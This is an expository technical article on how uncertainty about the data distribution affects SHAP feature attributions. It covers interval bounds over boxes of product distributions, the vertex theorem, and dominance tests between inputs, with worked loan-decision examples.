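# Feature dominance and irrelevancy tests: ranking and dropping model inputs when the data distribution is uncertain

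## Why does an input's attribution depend on the data distribution?

Feature dominance and irrelevancy tests check explanations of machine-learning models. A common way to explain a model's decision is to give each input a score for its share in that decision. The scores depend on the model and on how often each input takes each of its values in the population, which nobody knows exactly. A dominance test checks whether one input's score is at least as high as another's in every plausible population. An irrelevancy test checks whether an input's score is zero in at least one plausible population. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) formulated both tests and studied how hard they are to compute.

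Here, a binary classifier is a model that takes a list of inputs (also called features), each equal to 0 or 1, and returns either 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". An entity is a single case, such as one loan applicant, with a value for every input. An attribution is a number that expresses how much one input contributed to the model's output for one entity. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that makes loan decisions, where attributions measure how influential each input was in the decision on a specific applicant. An input that helped one applicant may have hurt another, so these attributions don't describe the model as a whole.

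### The Shapley value

Most of the attributions in this literature are based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's share is the difference between the profit with her and without her, averaged over all the groups of colleagues she could have joined.

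Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ players and $v(S)$ for the payoff that a subset $S$ of them achieves. The share of player $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution, which is what $i$ adds to the group $S$. The sum runs over every group that does not contain $i$. The fraction in front is a weight, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain as a probability in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ have arrived before $i$. The members of $S$ can line up in $|S|!$ ways and the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways, out of $n!$ orders altogether. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two.

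The rule is respected in large part because of a uniqueness theorem. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the whole payoff, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and each player's share in a sum of two games is the sum of their shares in the separate games. But the theorem assumes that $v$ is given, and a classifier alone does not determine which $v$ to use.

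### What it means to leave an input out

To treat inputs as players, one needs a payoff for every subset of inputs, and therefore an output for an applicant of whom only some inputs are known. Most models cannot produce one; they need a value in every field. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP (short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations"), got round this with an average. Hold the inputs in $S$ at the entity's own values, let the other inputs vary as they do in the population, and take the model's expected output:

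$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,M \mid \text{the inputs in } S \text{ have the entity's values}\,].$$

This $v$ is the value function, and an input's SHAP score is its Shapley value under $v$. An expected value requires a probability for each way of filling in the missing inputs, so *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) calls the data distribution an "additional ingredient" of the method, alongside the model and the entity.

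The SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the entity, which is $v$ with every input held, and its average output over the population, which is $v$ with none held. A change of distribution therefore changes the total as well as how it is divided among the inputs. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) compared several published methods that all claimed the uniqueness theorem as justification. They found that the methods gave quite different attributions for the same prediction, and traced the disagreement to the distribution from which each method draws the missing values. Sundararajan and Najmi say that this variety renders the uniqueness result "meaningless". That seems too strong, since the theorem still determines the division once $v$ is chosen, but the user still has to choose $v$, which is the harder part.

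In practice the distribution usually comes from a sample. Users of the SHAP software library supply a "background dataset", and the library simulates a missing input by substituting the values it takes there. According to the SHAP documentation, this dataset can be the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference value or a few representative points for larger ones. For models built from decision trees, the documentation recommends 100 to 1000 random rows, or using the number of training examples that ended in each leaf of the tree. ModelOriented, which publishes a similar package for the R language, gives 50 to 500 rows as typical. One can also use the sample only to estimate how common each value of each input is on its own (the empirical marginals), and draw the missing inputs separately from those estimates. Or one can assume a distribution without using data, such as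 the uniform distribution, in which all values are equally likely.

Any of these can be wrong. In the slides for a talk on their paper, Cifuentes and colleagues note that the distribution usually comes from prior knowledge or learning from data, and warn that mistakes in either can carry over into the ranking of inputs. It is less clear how much these mistakes matter. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) reports that scores and rankings were more stable with larger background samples, but it tested only one dataset and one deep-learning model. *RelShap* (2026) describes the effect of the choice of reference data as negligible as long as the data match the training distribution, but as a problem when they are shifted, heavily skewed or deliberately manipulated. The two positions are compatible, because a small error in the distribution can change the ranking of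 inputs whose scores are close together without affecting those whose scores are far apart.

### Product distributions

Cifuentes and colleagues consider only product distributions, in which all inputs are independent. If the inputs are binary, the probabilities $p_i$ that each input $i$ equals 1 are enough to specify the distribution. The probability of an entity is the product of one factor per input. For example, with three inputs $x$, $y$ and $z$, the entity $x=1$, $y=0$, $z=1$ has probability $p_x(1-p_y)p_z$. A distribution over 20 inputs therefore takes 20 numbers to specify, whereas without independence it would take $2^{20}-1$, a little over a million.

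Van den Broeck and colleagues give two reasons why people assume that inputs are independent. Training a classifier normally doesn't produce a model of the data distribution, so it helps to have one that is easy to estimate, and independence also makes many expected values easy to compute. A third advantage is that it no longer matters whether the missing values are drawn conditional on the known ones, since Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods give the same scores only under independence. Real inputs are seldom independent, however, and correlation itself makes it harder to choose which distributions to count as plausible.

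### One classifier, two rankings

A small example from the 2024 paper shows this dependence. The classifier has three inputs, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and accepts whenever at most one of them is 1. It therefore accepts 000, 001, 010 and 100 and rejects the other four combinations. The inputs could be three warning flags on a loan application, where the bank approves anyone with no more than one flag. The entity is 000, an applicant with no flags.

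We compare two populations in which half of all applicants have flag $x$ and half have flag $y$, so $p_x=p_y=1/2$. Three quarters of applicants have flag $z$ in the first population, and one quarter do in the second. We can compute the value function by counting cases. Suppose $p_z=3/4$ and no input is held fixed. With probability 1/4, $z$ is 0, and the bank approves with probability 3/4, since it rejects only applicants with both other flags. With probability 3/4, $z$ is 1, and the bank approves with probability 1/4, since it accepts only applicants with neither other flag. The value is therefore $(1/4)(3/4) + (3/4)(1/4) = 0.375$.

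| Inputs held at 0 | Expected output, $p_z=3/4$ | Expected output, $p_z=1/4$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| $x$ alone | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| $y$ alone | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| $z$ alone | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| any two, or all three | 1 | 1 |

The score of $z$ in the population with $p_z=3/4$ is now a matter of putting the weights in front of the differences:

$$\tfrac13(0.75-0.375)+\tfrac16(1-0.625)+\tfrac16(1-0.625)+\tfrac13(1-1)=0.25.$$

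The same sum for $x$ is

$$\tfrac13(0.625-0.375)+\tfrac16(1-0.625)+\tfrac16(1-0.75)+\tfrac13(1-1)=0.1875,$$

and $y$, which plays the same part as $x$, also gets 0.1875. So $z$ comes first. With $p_z=1/4$ the calculation gives $z$ about 0.083 and $x$ and $y$ about 0.146 each, and $z$ comes last. The bank's rule is the same and so is the applicant.

The two populations differ in how much one learns from $z=0$. Where most applicants have the flag, its absence is unusual, and learning of it doubles the chance of approval from 0.375 to 0.75, whereas where few have it, the chance rises only from 0.625 to 0.75. Cifuentes and colleagues find this behaviour intuitive, but Merrick and Taly are more critical. They consider a firm that hires only men who are good lifters, in a population where 90% are men and half are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, a product distribution with those proportions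 gives attributions of 0.075 to being male and 0.475 to lifting, although the two conditions play the same role in the rule. A uniform distribution gives 0.375 to each. Merrick and Taly regard the unequal result as an artifact of the input distribution. Their own reading of attributions makes it less troubling, though. They hold that an attribution explains a prediction in contrast to a set of reference cases, so changing those cases changes the question being answered. On that reading, both of the bank's rankings are correct, each for its own population, and the difficulty arises when one does not know which population one has.

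A small estimation error can put the inputs in the wrong order. In the bank example the scores cross at $p_z=1/2$, where the three inputs are interchangeable and each scores 1/6. Suppose the true $p_z$ is 1/2, and an analyst who has the correct $p_x$ and $p_y$ estimates $p_z$ from 100 random rows. The standard error is 0.05, so estimates of 0.45 and 0.55 are both unremarkable. At 0.55, $z$ ranks first, with a score of about 0.18 against 0.17 for each of the other two. At 0.45 it ranks last, with 0.15 against about 0.16.

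### Signs, and what people do with the scores

All the scores so far were positive, because every flag that is down moves the output towards acceptance. In general, SHAP scores for a binary classifier run from −1 to 1, with positive values for inputs that push the output towards acceptance and negative values for those that push it towards rejection. The bank rejects applicant 110, whose flags $x$ and $y$ are up. With all three probabilities at 1/2, $x$ and $y$ score −1/3 each and $z$ scores +1/6. Their sum is −1/2, which is the output of 0 minus the average output of 1/2. Here $z$ ranks first by signed score but last by absolute value. The dominance test of Cifuentes and colleagues compares signed scores, so "higher" there means "more in favour of acceptance", which is not always what people mean when they call an input important.

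People use such scores mainly to rank inputs and to decide which to drop. A lender who has to give a rejected applicant reasons, for example, will want to name the inputs that counted most. Chen and colleagues list the adverse action notices of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act among the explanations that regulators now demand. According to *RoSHAP* (2026), analysts who select features with SHAP typically rank them by the average size of their scores over many cases and keep the top of the list. A score of zero seems an even stronger reason to drop an input, at least for the case at hand. Any error in the distribution carries over into both uses.

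Cifuentes and colleagues consider every distribution consistent with the evidence, rather than looking for a better estimate of one. For example, they give each $p_i$ an interval and ask which statements about the scores hold for all the distributions this allows. This can establish a ranking even when the distribution remains uncertain. In the bank example, with the applicant 000 and with $p_x$ and $p_y$ known to be 1/2, $z$ outranks the other two inputs at every value of $p_z$ above 1/2. An analyst who is sure only that $p_z$ lies between 0.6 and 0.8 can therefore report that ranking with confidence. If the interval is 0.4 to 0.6, the analyst cannot, because it includes values below 1/2.

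## How can an attribution be bounded over a whole set of distributions?

In the last example only $p_z$ was uncertain. Usually all the probabilities are, so each input $i$ has its own interval $[a_i,b_i]$, and the plausible distributions are the product distributions whose probabilities all lie in their intervals. We call this set of distributions a box for any number of inputs, although it is a rectangle when only two are uncertain. If the analyst knows a probability exactly, its interval has zero width. The corners of the box, also called vertices, are the distributions in which every probability is at one end of its interval.

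Computing the score at the corners of a box of distributions is enough to bound the score over the whole box, because the score depends on the probabilities in a simple way. The box contains infinitely many distributions, so nobody can compute the score under each of them.

### The SHAP polynomial

Fix the classifier, the entity and the input to be scored, and let only the probabilities vary. The SHAP score is then a function of $p_1,\dots,p_n$, which Cifuentes and colleagues call the SHAP polynomial. For flag $z$ of the applicant 000 in the bank example, it is

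$$\tfrac16\,p_z\,(3p_x+3p_y-4p_xp_y).$$

With $p_x=p_y=1/2$ this reduces to $p_z/3$, which gives the scores of 0.25 and 0.083 that we found earlier for $p_z=3/4$ and $p_z=1/4$.

The formula contains products of different probabilities, such as $p_xp_y$, but no squares. Such a polynomial is multilinear, meaning that it is linear in each probability when the others are held fixed. The SHAP polynomial is multilinear for every binary classifier and every entity. This is because the expected output $v(S)$ is the total probability of the ways of filling in the missing inputs that lead to acceptance. Under a product distribution, the probability of each way has one factor per missing input, either $p_i$ or $1-p_i$, so no probability is multiplied by itself. The score only adds and subtracts these expected values with fixed weights, so it contains no squares either.

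### A closed form

We can rearrange the definition of the score into a shorter formula that makes the role of each probability visible.

We first recode the inputs so that the entity is all zeros. Wherever the entity has a 1, we swap that input's labels 0 and 1 and replace $p_i$ by $1-p_i$. Its interval $[a_i,b_i]$ becomes $[1-b_i,1-a_i]$, so the recoding maps the box to another box and corners to corners. After the recoding, $p_i$ is the share of the population that differs from the entity on input $i$.

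Let $x$ be the input to be scored, and let $D$ be the model's output with $x=0$ minus its output with $x=1$. $D$ depends on the values of the other inputs. It is 1 where the entity's value of $x$ leads to acceptance and the other value would lead to rejection, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 where $x$ makes no difference. If we score $z$ in the bank example, $D$ is 1 when exactly one of the other two flags is up, because $z$ affects the decision only in that case.

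Every function of binary inputs is a sum of products of those inputs with suitable coefficients. Write $u_i$ for the value of input $i$, and

$$D=\sum_T a_T\prod_{i\in T}u_i,$$

where $T$ runs over all sets of inputs other than $x$, including the empty set. One finds the coefficients by working up from the smallest sets. The coefficient of the empty set is the value of $D$ when all the other inputs are 0, the coefficient of a single input is the change in $D$ when that input alone goes to 1, and so on. For $z$ in the bank example this gives $D=u_x+u_y-2u_xu_y$. With one flag up the sum is 1, and with both up it is $1+1-2=0$.

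Suppose the inputs in a group $S$ are already held at 0, and we now hold $x$ at 0 as well. This changes the output by $D$ for the share $p_x$ of the population with $x \neq 0$, and changes nothing for the rest. The marginal contribution of $x$ to $S$ is therefore $p_x$ times the expected value of $D$ with $S$ held at 0. In that expected value, the product for a set $T$ is zero if $S$ contains any member of $T$, and otherwise, by independence, it is the product of the probabilities in $T$.

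It remains to add up the Shapley weights of the groups in which the term for $T$ survives, which are the groups containing no member of $T$. Since each weight is the probability that exactly the group's members come before $x$ in a random order, the weights we need add up to the probability that $x$ comes before every member of $T$. There are $|T|+1$ inputs in $T$ and $x$ together, each equally likely to come first, so that probability is $1/(|T|+1)$. The score of $x$ is

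$$\phi_x=p_x\sum_T\frac{a_T}{|T|+1}\prod_{i\in T}p_i.$$

For $z$ in the bank example, the two single inputs have coefficient 1 and divisor 2, and the pair has coefficient −2 and divisor 3. The formula gives $p_z\left(\tfrac12p_x+\tfrac12p_y-\tfrac23p_xp_y\right)$, which is the polynomial above with the factor 1/6 multiplied out.

The divisor also has a reading in terms of sharing. The bank's rule as a whole is $1-u_xu_y-u_xu_z-u_yu_z+2u_xu_yu_z$. The applicant 000 gets an output of 1, so the amount to divide among the three inputs is 1 minus the average output, or

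$$p_xp_y+p_xp_z+p_yp_z-2p_xp_yp_z.$$

The Shapley value splits each product equally among the inputs that appear in it. Flag $z$ receives half of $p_xp_z$, half of $p_yp_z$ and a third of $-2p_xp_yp_z$, as before. The equal split follows from the conditions that define the Shapley value, because the inputs in a product are interchangeable (holding any one of them at 0 makes the product 0) and inputs outside the product have no effect on it.

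Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, derived the same rule in a different way while designing a fast SHAP algorithm for decision trees. In their formula, a term of weight $w$ that requires $k$ inputs to be missing contributes $-w/k$ to the score of each of those inputs. The principle is much older than SHAP. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) credits Harsanyi (1963) with the result that the Shapley value divides each group's joint effect equally among its members, and *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) includes a proof with the same divisor, which is one more than the number of other inputs involved.

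An older result on voting helps explain what the score averages over. *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (Kalai and Lifshitz, 2025) recounts Owen's finding about voting rules in which an extra yes vote never turns a yes outcome into a no. If every voter votes yes with probability $t$, the chance that a particular vote is decisive, averaged over $t$ from 0 to 1, is that voter's Shapley value. Something similar holds here, because the average of $t^k$ over the same range is $1/(k+1)$. The score of $x$ is $p_x$ times the expected value of $D$, averaged over populations in which all the other probabilities have shrunk to a fraction $t$ of their real values. Most of these populations resemble the entity more than the real population does, so effects that require several inputs to differ from the entity at once count for less in the score than they would in a plain average over the real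 population.

The closed form also shows that the input's own probability, $p_x$, only scales its score. Changing $p_x$ can change the size of the score but cannot turn a positive score negative. If $p_x$ is 0, the score is 0 because everyone in the population shares the entity's value of $x$.

### Why the extremes lie at the corners

The vertex theorem holds that a multilinear polynomial reaches its highest and lowest values over a box at corners of the box. To prove it, we start from any distribution in the box and fix all the probabilities except the first. The score is then a straight line in that probability, so we can move the probability to one end of its interval without lowering the score. We choose the top if the line slopes upwards, the bottom if it slopes downwards, and either end if it is flat. We leave the first probability there and do the same with each of the others in turn.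 This takes us to a corner where the score is at least as high as the one we started with, so no distribution in the box can have a higher score than the best corner. For the lowest score, we make each move in the opposite direction.

Cifuentes and colleagues describe the theorem as well known and prove it with a similar argument. Another proof follows from a formula that Aydin Gol and Belta (2012), in *Time-Constrained Temporal Logic Control of Multi-Affine Systems*, took from earlier work by Belta and Habets. They used it to control dynamical systems, where the same type of function appears. The function's value at any point in a box is a weighted average of its values at the corners, with more weight on corners closer to the point. The value therefore cannot be above the largest corner value or below the smallest. At the centre of the box all the weights are equal, so the score is the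 plain average of the corner scores.

The theorem depends on the shape of the region. Suppose the bank's analyst knows that flags $x$ and $y$ are equally common but has no idea how common. The plausible distributions then have $p_x=p_y=t$ for some $t$ between 0 and 1, and the score of $z$ is $p_z(t-\tfrac23t^2)$, which contains a square. The score is 0 at $t=0$ and about $0.333\,p_z$ at $t=1$, but it peaks at $0.375\,p_z$ when $t=3/4$, so checking only the ends would underestimate the maximum. For closed and bounded regions in general, the argument of Cifuentes and colleagues shows only that the extremes lie somewhere on the boundary, which is much less useful than a finite list of corners.

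### Computing a SHAP interval

An input's SHAP interval over a box runs from its lowest to its highest score there. Every value in between also occurs, since the score changes continuously with the probabilities. By the theorem, we can find the interval by computing the score at each of the $2^n$ corners and keeping the smallest and the largest. Any method that computes SHAP scores exactly under a product distribution works at the corners.

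One of the boxes in the 2024 paper has $p_x$ between 1/3 and 1/2, $p_y$ fixed at 1 and $p_z$ between 1/3 and 2/3. In the bank example, every applicant has flag $y$, and the other two flags are uncertain. Since $p_y$ is fixed, the box has only four distinct corners, and the score of $z$ simplifies to $p_z(3-p_x)/6$.

| $p_x$ | $p_z$ | Score of $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/27 ≈ 0.148 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 8/27 ≈ 0.296 |
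| 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/36 ≈ 0.139 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/18 ≈ 0.278 |

The SHAP interval of $z$ is therefore 5/36 to 8/27. Checking only the cases where all the probabilities are low or all are high gives 4/27 and 5/18 here, which misses both extremes. Drawing distributions at random from inside the box also tends to make the interval look narrower than it is, because the sample will almost never include a corner.

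In their second box, $p_x$ is 1/2, $p_y$ lies between 1/2 and 1, and $p_z$ lies between 0 and 1/2. The score of $z$ runs from 0 to 5/24, or about 0.208. The minimum occurs at both corners with $p_z=0$ and everywhere on the edge between them, so an extreme can occur away from the corners, but never only there. Raising $p_y$ increases the score in this box, whereas raising $p_x$ lowered it in the first, even though $x$ and $y$ play the same role in the bank's rule. The score of $z$ changes with $p_x$ at a slope of $p_z(3-4p_y)/6$, which is positive when $p_y$ is below 3/4 and negative when it is above. Which end of one probability's range gives the highest or lowest score therefore depends on the other probabilities, so one cannot in general choose the ends one input at a time.

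The input's own probability, $p_x$, is the exception because it only multiplies the rest of the formula. We need only find the largest and smallest values the sum takes at the corners for the other inputs, then choose the end of the interval for $p_x$ that makes the result most extreme. This halves the work, but each further uncertain input still doubles it, which becomes a serious obstacle for models with many inputs.

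The full search is easy with few inputs. Cifuentes and colleagues tried it on the California Housing dataset, which has 20,640 records and eight inputs. They made each input binary, mostly according to whether it was above its average, and trained a decision tree to predict whether house values were above average. With eight uncertain probabilities, each box has 256 corners. The researchers derived each input's SHAP polynomial for 20 randomly chosen entities and evaluated it at every corner, for a total of 40,960 scores per box. For the entity they plotted, the intervals of the two highest-ranked inputs, median income and closeness to the ocean, shrank as larger samples gave narrower boxes.

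### Width, sign and ambiguity

The width of a SHAP interval is how much an input's score could change given the analyst's uncertainty about the population. Cifuentes and colleagues take a narrow interval as a sign that the score is robust. This is reasonable for a given box, but an interval can be narrow for different reasons. The analyst may have good estimates of the probabilities, or the score may barely depend on them. Nearly everyone may also share the entity's value of the input, so that the factor $p_x$ keeps both the score and its interval small. We can therefore learn little about the models by comparing widths across studies with different boxes.

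The corner scores also indicate which probability is most worth estimating more precisely. In the table above, the interval for $z$ is about 0.157 wide, and nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty about $p_z$. If the analyst learned that $p_z$ was exactly 1/3, the interval would shrink to $[0.139, 0.148]$. Learning that $p_x$ was exactly 1/3 would leave it at $[0.148, 0.296]$, almost as wide as before.

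A SHAP interval does not show which of its values are more likely, so its midpoint is not a best estimate. The interval's meaning also depends on the source of the uncertainty. For example, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compute intervals in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* by adding a few unlabelled cases to the leaves of a tree, rather than by varying the input distribution.

The sign of the scores in an interval often matters more than the interval's width. If the whole interval lies above zero, the entity's value of the input pushes the output towards acceptance under every distribution in the box, and if it lies below zero, towards rejection. An input is ambiguous when its score is positive under one distribution in the box and negative under another. By the vertex theorem, this happens exactly when one corner has a positive score and another a negative score, so a search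 can stop once it finds one of each. Cifuentes and colleagues suggest checking for ambiguity as a simpler test of robustness than computing the whole interval. An interval that only touches zero, such as the one from 0 to 5/24, is not ambiguous, because the score is never negative.

Sometimes the model alone is enough to determine the sign of a score. In the bank example, an additional flag can never help an applicant, so $D$ is never negative. The score is $p_z$ times an average of values of $D$, so it can't be negative either. An analyst who knows nothing about the population has to let all three probabilities range from 0 to 1, but can still conclude that the score of $z$ for the applicant 000 is between 0 and 1/2. The same reasoning determines the sign of the score for any input that can only push the model's output in one direction.

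Ambiguity thus requires an input that helps some people and hurts others, but this is not sufficient. For example, if a model accepts when its two inputs $x$ and $y$ are equal, then for the entity 00, having $x=0$ helps if $y$ is 0 and hurts if $y$ is 1. The closed form still gives $x$ a score of $p_x(1-p_y)$, which is never negative. Even if everyone else has $y=1$, the entity's own value of $y$ comes before $x$ in half of the orders, and in those orders $x=0$ helps.

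A lender with two kinds of loan provides a case that is ambiguous. Let $x$ be 0 for a small loan and 1 for a large one. For a small loan the lender asks only for a payslip ($y=1$), and for a large loan only for a guarantor ($z=1$). The entity is 000, someone who wants a small loan, has neither document and is rejected. Changing the size of the loan matters only for people who have exactly one of the documents, so $D=u_y-u_z$, and the score of the loan size is

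$$\tfrac12\,p_x\,(p_y-p_z).$$

Asking for a small loan counts in this applicant's favour if payslips are more common than guarantors in the population, and against the applicant if they are less common. Suppose that 20% to 40% of applicants want a large loan, 40% to 60% have a payslip and 30% to 50% have a guarantor. The SHAP interval then runs from −0.02 to 0.06. To determine the sign, the lender has to find out whether payslips or guarantors are more common, because a better estimate of how many applicants want a large loan would not determine it.

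## When can one input be certified to outrank another?

A SHAP interval bounds one input's score, but a ranking compares two scores that both change with the distribution. The lender in the last example may want to tell a rejected applicant that the missing payslip counted more than the missing guarantor, whatever the exact make-up of the applicant pool. Separate bounds on the two scores sometimes establish this, but they can overlap even when the ranking is certain.

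Fix a classifier, an entity and a box. Input $x$ dominates input $y$ if

$$\phi_x(p)\ \ge\ \phi_y(p)\quad\text{for every distribution } p \text{ in the box.}$$

Cifuentes and colleagues introduce dominance as "a safe way to compare features under uncertainty". Input $x$ dominates input $y$ if, under each distribution in the box, $x$ scores at least as high as $y$ does under that same distribution. If $x$ does not dominate $y$, then $y$ scores strictly higher under at least one distribution in the box. But $y$ does not necessarily dominate $x$, because $x$ may score higher under another. We call the two inputs incomparable when each scores strictly higher than the other under some distribution in the box.

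### The difference polynomial

To test dominance, we subtract one SHAP polynomial from the other. Both polynomials are multilinear, so their difference $\phi_x-\phi_y$ is too. By the vertex theorem, the difference takes its lowest value at a corner of the box. Input $x$ therefore dominates $y$ exactly when the difference is zero or more at every corner.

Similarly, $y$ dominates $x$ if the difference is zero or less at every corner. If it is zero at every corner, the two scores are equal throughout the box. If it is positive at one corner and negative at another, the inputs are incomparable, and the analyst can present those two corners as populations in which the inputs rank in opposite orders. The analyst can check all of this by computing both scores at each corner and subtracting, without writing out the polynomials.

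Writing out the difference does show what the comparison depends on, however. We saw that the Shapley value divides a sum of products of probabilities, and splits each product equally among the inputs that appear in it. If a product contains both $x$ and $y$, both inputs receive the same share of it, and the shares cancel. Let $g_U$ be the coefficient of the product for the set of inputs $U$. Then

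$$\phi_x-\phi_y=\sum_{U\ni x,\ U\not\ni y}\frac{g_U}{|U|}\prod_{i\in U}p_i\;-\sum_{U\ni y,\ U\not\ni x}\frac{g_U}{|U|}\prod_{i\in U}p_i .$$

For the bank's applicant 000, the sum to divide is $p_xp_y+p_xp_z+p_yp_z-2p_xp_yp_z$. When we compare $z$ with $x$, the second and fourth products cancel because they contain both inputs. Half of $p_yp_z$ and half of $p_xp_y$ remain, so

$$\phi_z-\phi_x=\tfrac12\,p_y\,(p_z-p_x).$$

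This difference is simpler than either score. Flag $z$ outranks flag $x$ wherever $z$ is more common, and $p_y$ affects only the size of the gap. More generally, whenever the model treats two inputs identically and the entity has the same value for both, the difference between their scores is $p_x-p_y$ times a factor that does not contain $p_x$ or $p_y$. If that factor is never negative in the box, the ranking depends only on which of the two values is rarer in the population.

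Some inputs tie under every distribution. Suppose a model accepts unless $x$ and $y$ are both 1, and the entity is 00. The only product is $p_xp_y$, and each input gets half of it, so the two scores are equal even if 1% of applicants have $x=1$ and 90% have $y=1$.

### Overlapping intervals with a certain ranking

Suppose the bank's analyst knows that 40% to 50% of applicants have flag $x$ and 50% to 60% have flag $z$, but knows only that 10% to 90% have flag $y$. These three ranges form a box with eight corners.

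| $p_x$ | $p_y$ | $p_z$ | Score of $z$ | Score of $x$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.107 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.134 | 0.124 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.160 | 0.045 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.246 | 0.156 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.155 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.195 | 0.045 |

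The SHAP interval of $z$ runs from about 0.112 to 0.246 and that of $x$ from about 0.107 to 0.200. The intervals overlap for most of their length, but the SHAP score of $z$ minus that of $x$ is never negative, so $z$ dominates $x$.

The intervals don't show this because their ends come from different populations. The lowest score of $z$, 0.112, occurs where 10% of applicants have flag $y$, and the highest score of $x$, 0.200, occurs where 90% do, so no single population produces both. Subtracting the intervals gives a range of −0.088 to 0.139 for the difference, but its true range is 0 to 0.090.

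Better information about $p_y$ would not remove the overlap. If the analyst learned that $p_y$ was exactly 0.1, the intervals would still overlap almost completely, at 0.112 to 0.160 for $z$ and 0.107 to 0.155 for $x$. Both scores would still depend on $p_x$ and $p_z$, and at that value of $p_y$, raising either one raises both scores.

We can also establish dominance by comparing the intervals directly. If the lowest score of $x$ is above the highest score of $y$, which we call interval separation, then $x$ dominates $y$, because $x$ then scores higher than $y$ under every distribution. An input can still dominate another when their intervals overlap, as in the bank example and in cases that Cifuentes and colleagues found in housing data.

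How much information is lost by comparing only the intervals depends on how much the two scores rely on the same probabilities. If a model's output is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, each score depends only on its own input's probability. One input's lowest score can then occur together with another's highest, so subtracting the intervals gives the exact range of the difference. Most classifiers combine their inputs in some way, so their scores share probabilities and comparing the intervals is too cautious.

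A small change to the intervals can undo the dominance in the bank example. The difference is 0 at the two corners where $x$ and $z$ are equally common. If the interval for $p_z$ started at 0.45 instead of 0.5, the difference would be −0.0225 at the corner with $p_x=0.5$ and $p_y=0.9$, and the flags would be incomparable. It therefore makes sense to report the smallest difference along with the verdict.

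### The same distinction in decision theory

The choice between comparing intervals and comparing differences predates SHAP. It comes from the theory of imprecise probabilities, which represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions when there is too little information to choose one. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for choosing among options in this situation.

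One rule, interval dominance, rejects an option if its highest expected gain is below the lowest expected gain of some other option. Another is maximality, which Troffaes takes from Walley's 1991 book. Option $d$ is preferred to option $e$ if the expected value of $d$'s gain minus $e$'s gain is positive under every distribution in the set, and an option is maximal if no other option is preferred to it. Interval separation corresponds to interval dominance, and dominance between inputs corresponds to Walley's pairwise preference, except that Walley's is strict.

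Troffaes gives the example of a coin that lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 for heads and nothing for tails. Another pays 4.1 for heads and loses 0.3 for tails. The expected gain of the first bet lies between 1.12 and 2.80, and that of the second between about 0.93 and 2.78. Because these intervals overlap, interval dominance keeps both bets. But the first bet's payoff is 0.1 lower than the second's for heads and 0.3 higher for tails, so its expected gain is at least 0.02 higher for every probability in the permitted range. Maximality therefore rejects the second bet. Troffaes proves that maximality rejects every option that interval dominance rejects, and may reject others too.

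Interval dominance takes less computation than pairwise comparison. For $n$ options it requires $2n$ bounds, an upper and a lower one for each, whereas pairwise comparison requires $n^2-n$. With eight options, that is 16 against 56. Troffaes suggests using intervals as a quick first filter before the pairwise test. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019) tried this in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, and it helped only one of the three algorithms they compared.

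For SHAP scores, using only the intervals saves even less computation if one searches the corners. Both methods require the score of every input at every corner, which is nearly all of the work. The pairwise comparisons then need only subtractions, so there is little reason to skip them.

*An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) addresses the same difficulty within a single score. The model's predicted class probabilities are uncertain, and each term of the Shapley sum is the difference between two distances measured from the same unknown probability distribution. Bounding the two distances separately may give intervals that are too wide, because the unknown distribution can then take a different value in each. The paper therefore uses a single distribution within each term, but lets it vary from one term to the next because the full problem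 would be extremely hard to solve. For product distributions in a box, the vertex theorem makes it possible to treat all the terms together, at least when there are few enough corners to check.

### Partial orders and tiers

Unlike an ordinary ranking, dominance may leave some pairs of inputs unordered, so it gives a partial order. The order is transitive, meaning that if $x$ dominates $y$ and $y$ dominates $z$, then $x$ dominates $z$, because both inequalities hold under every distribution in the box. Inputs that tie throughout the box share a place in the order.

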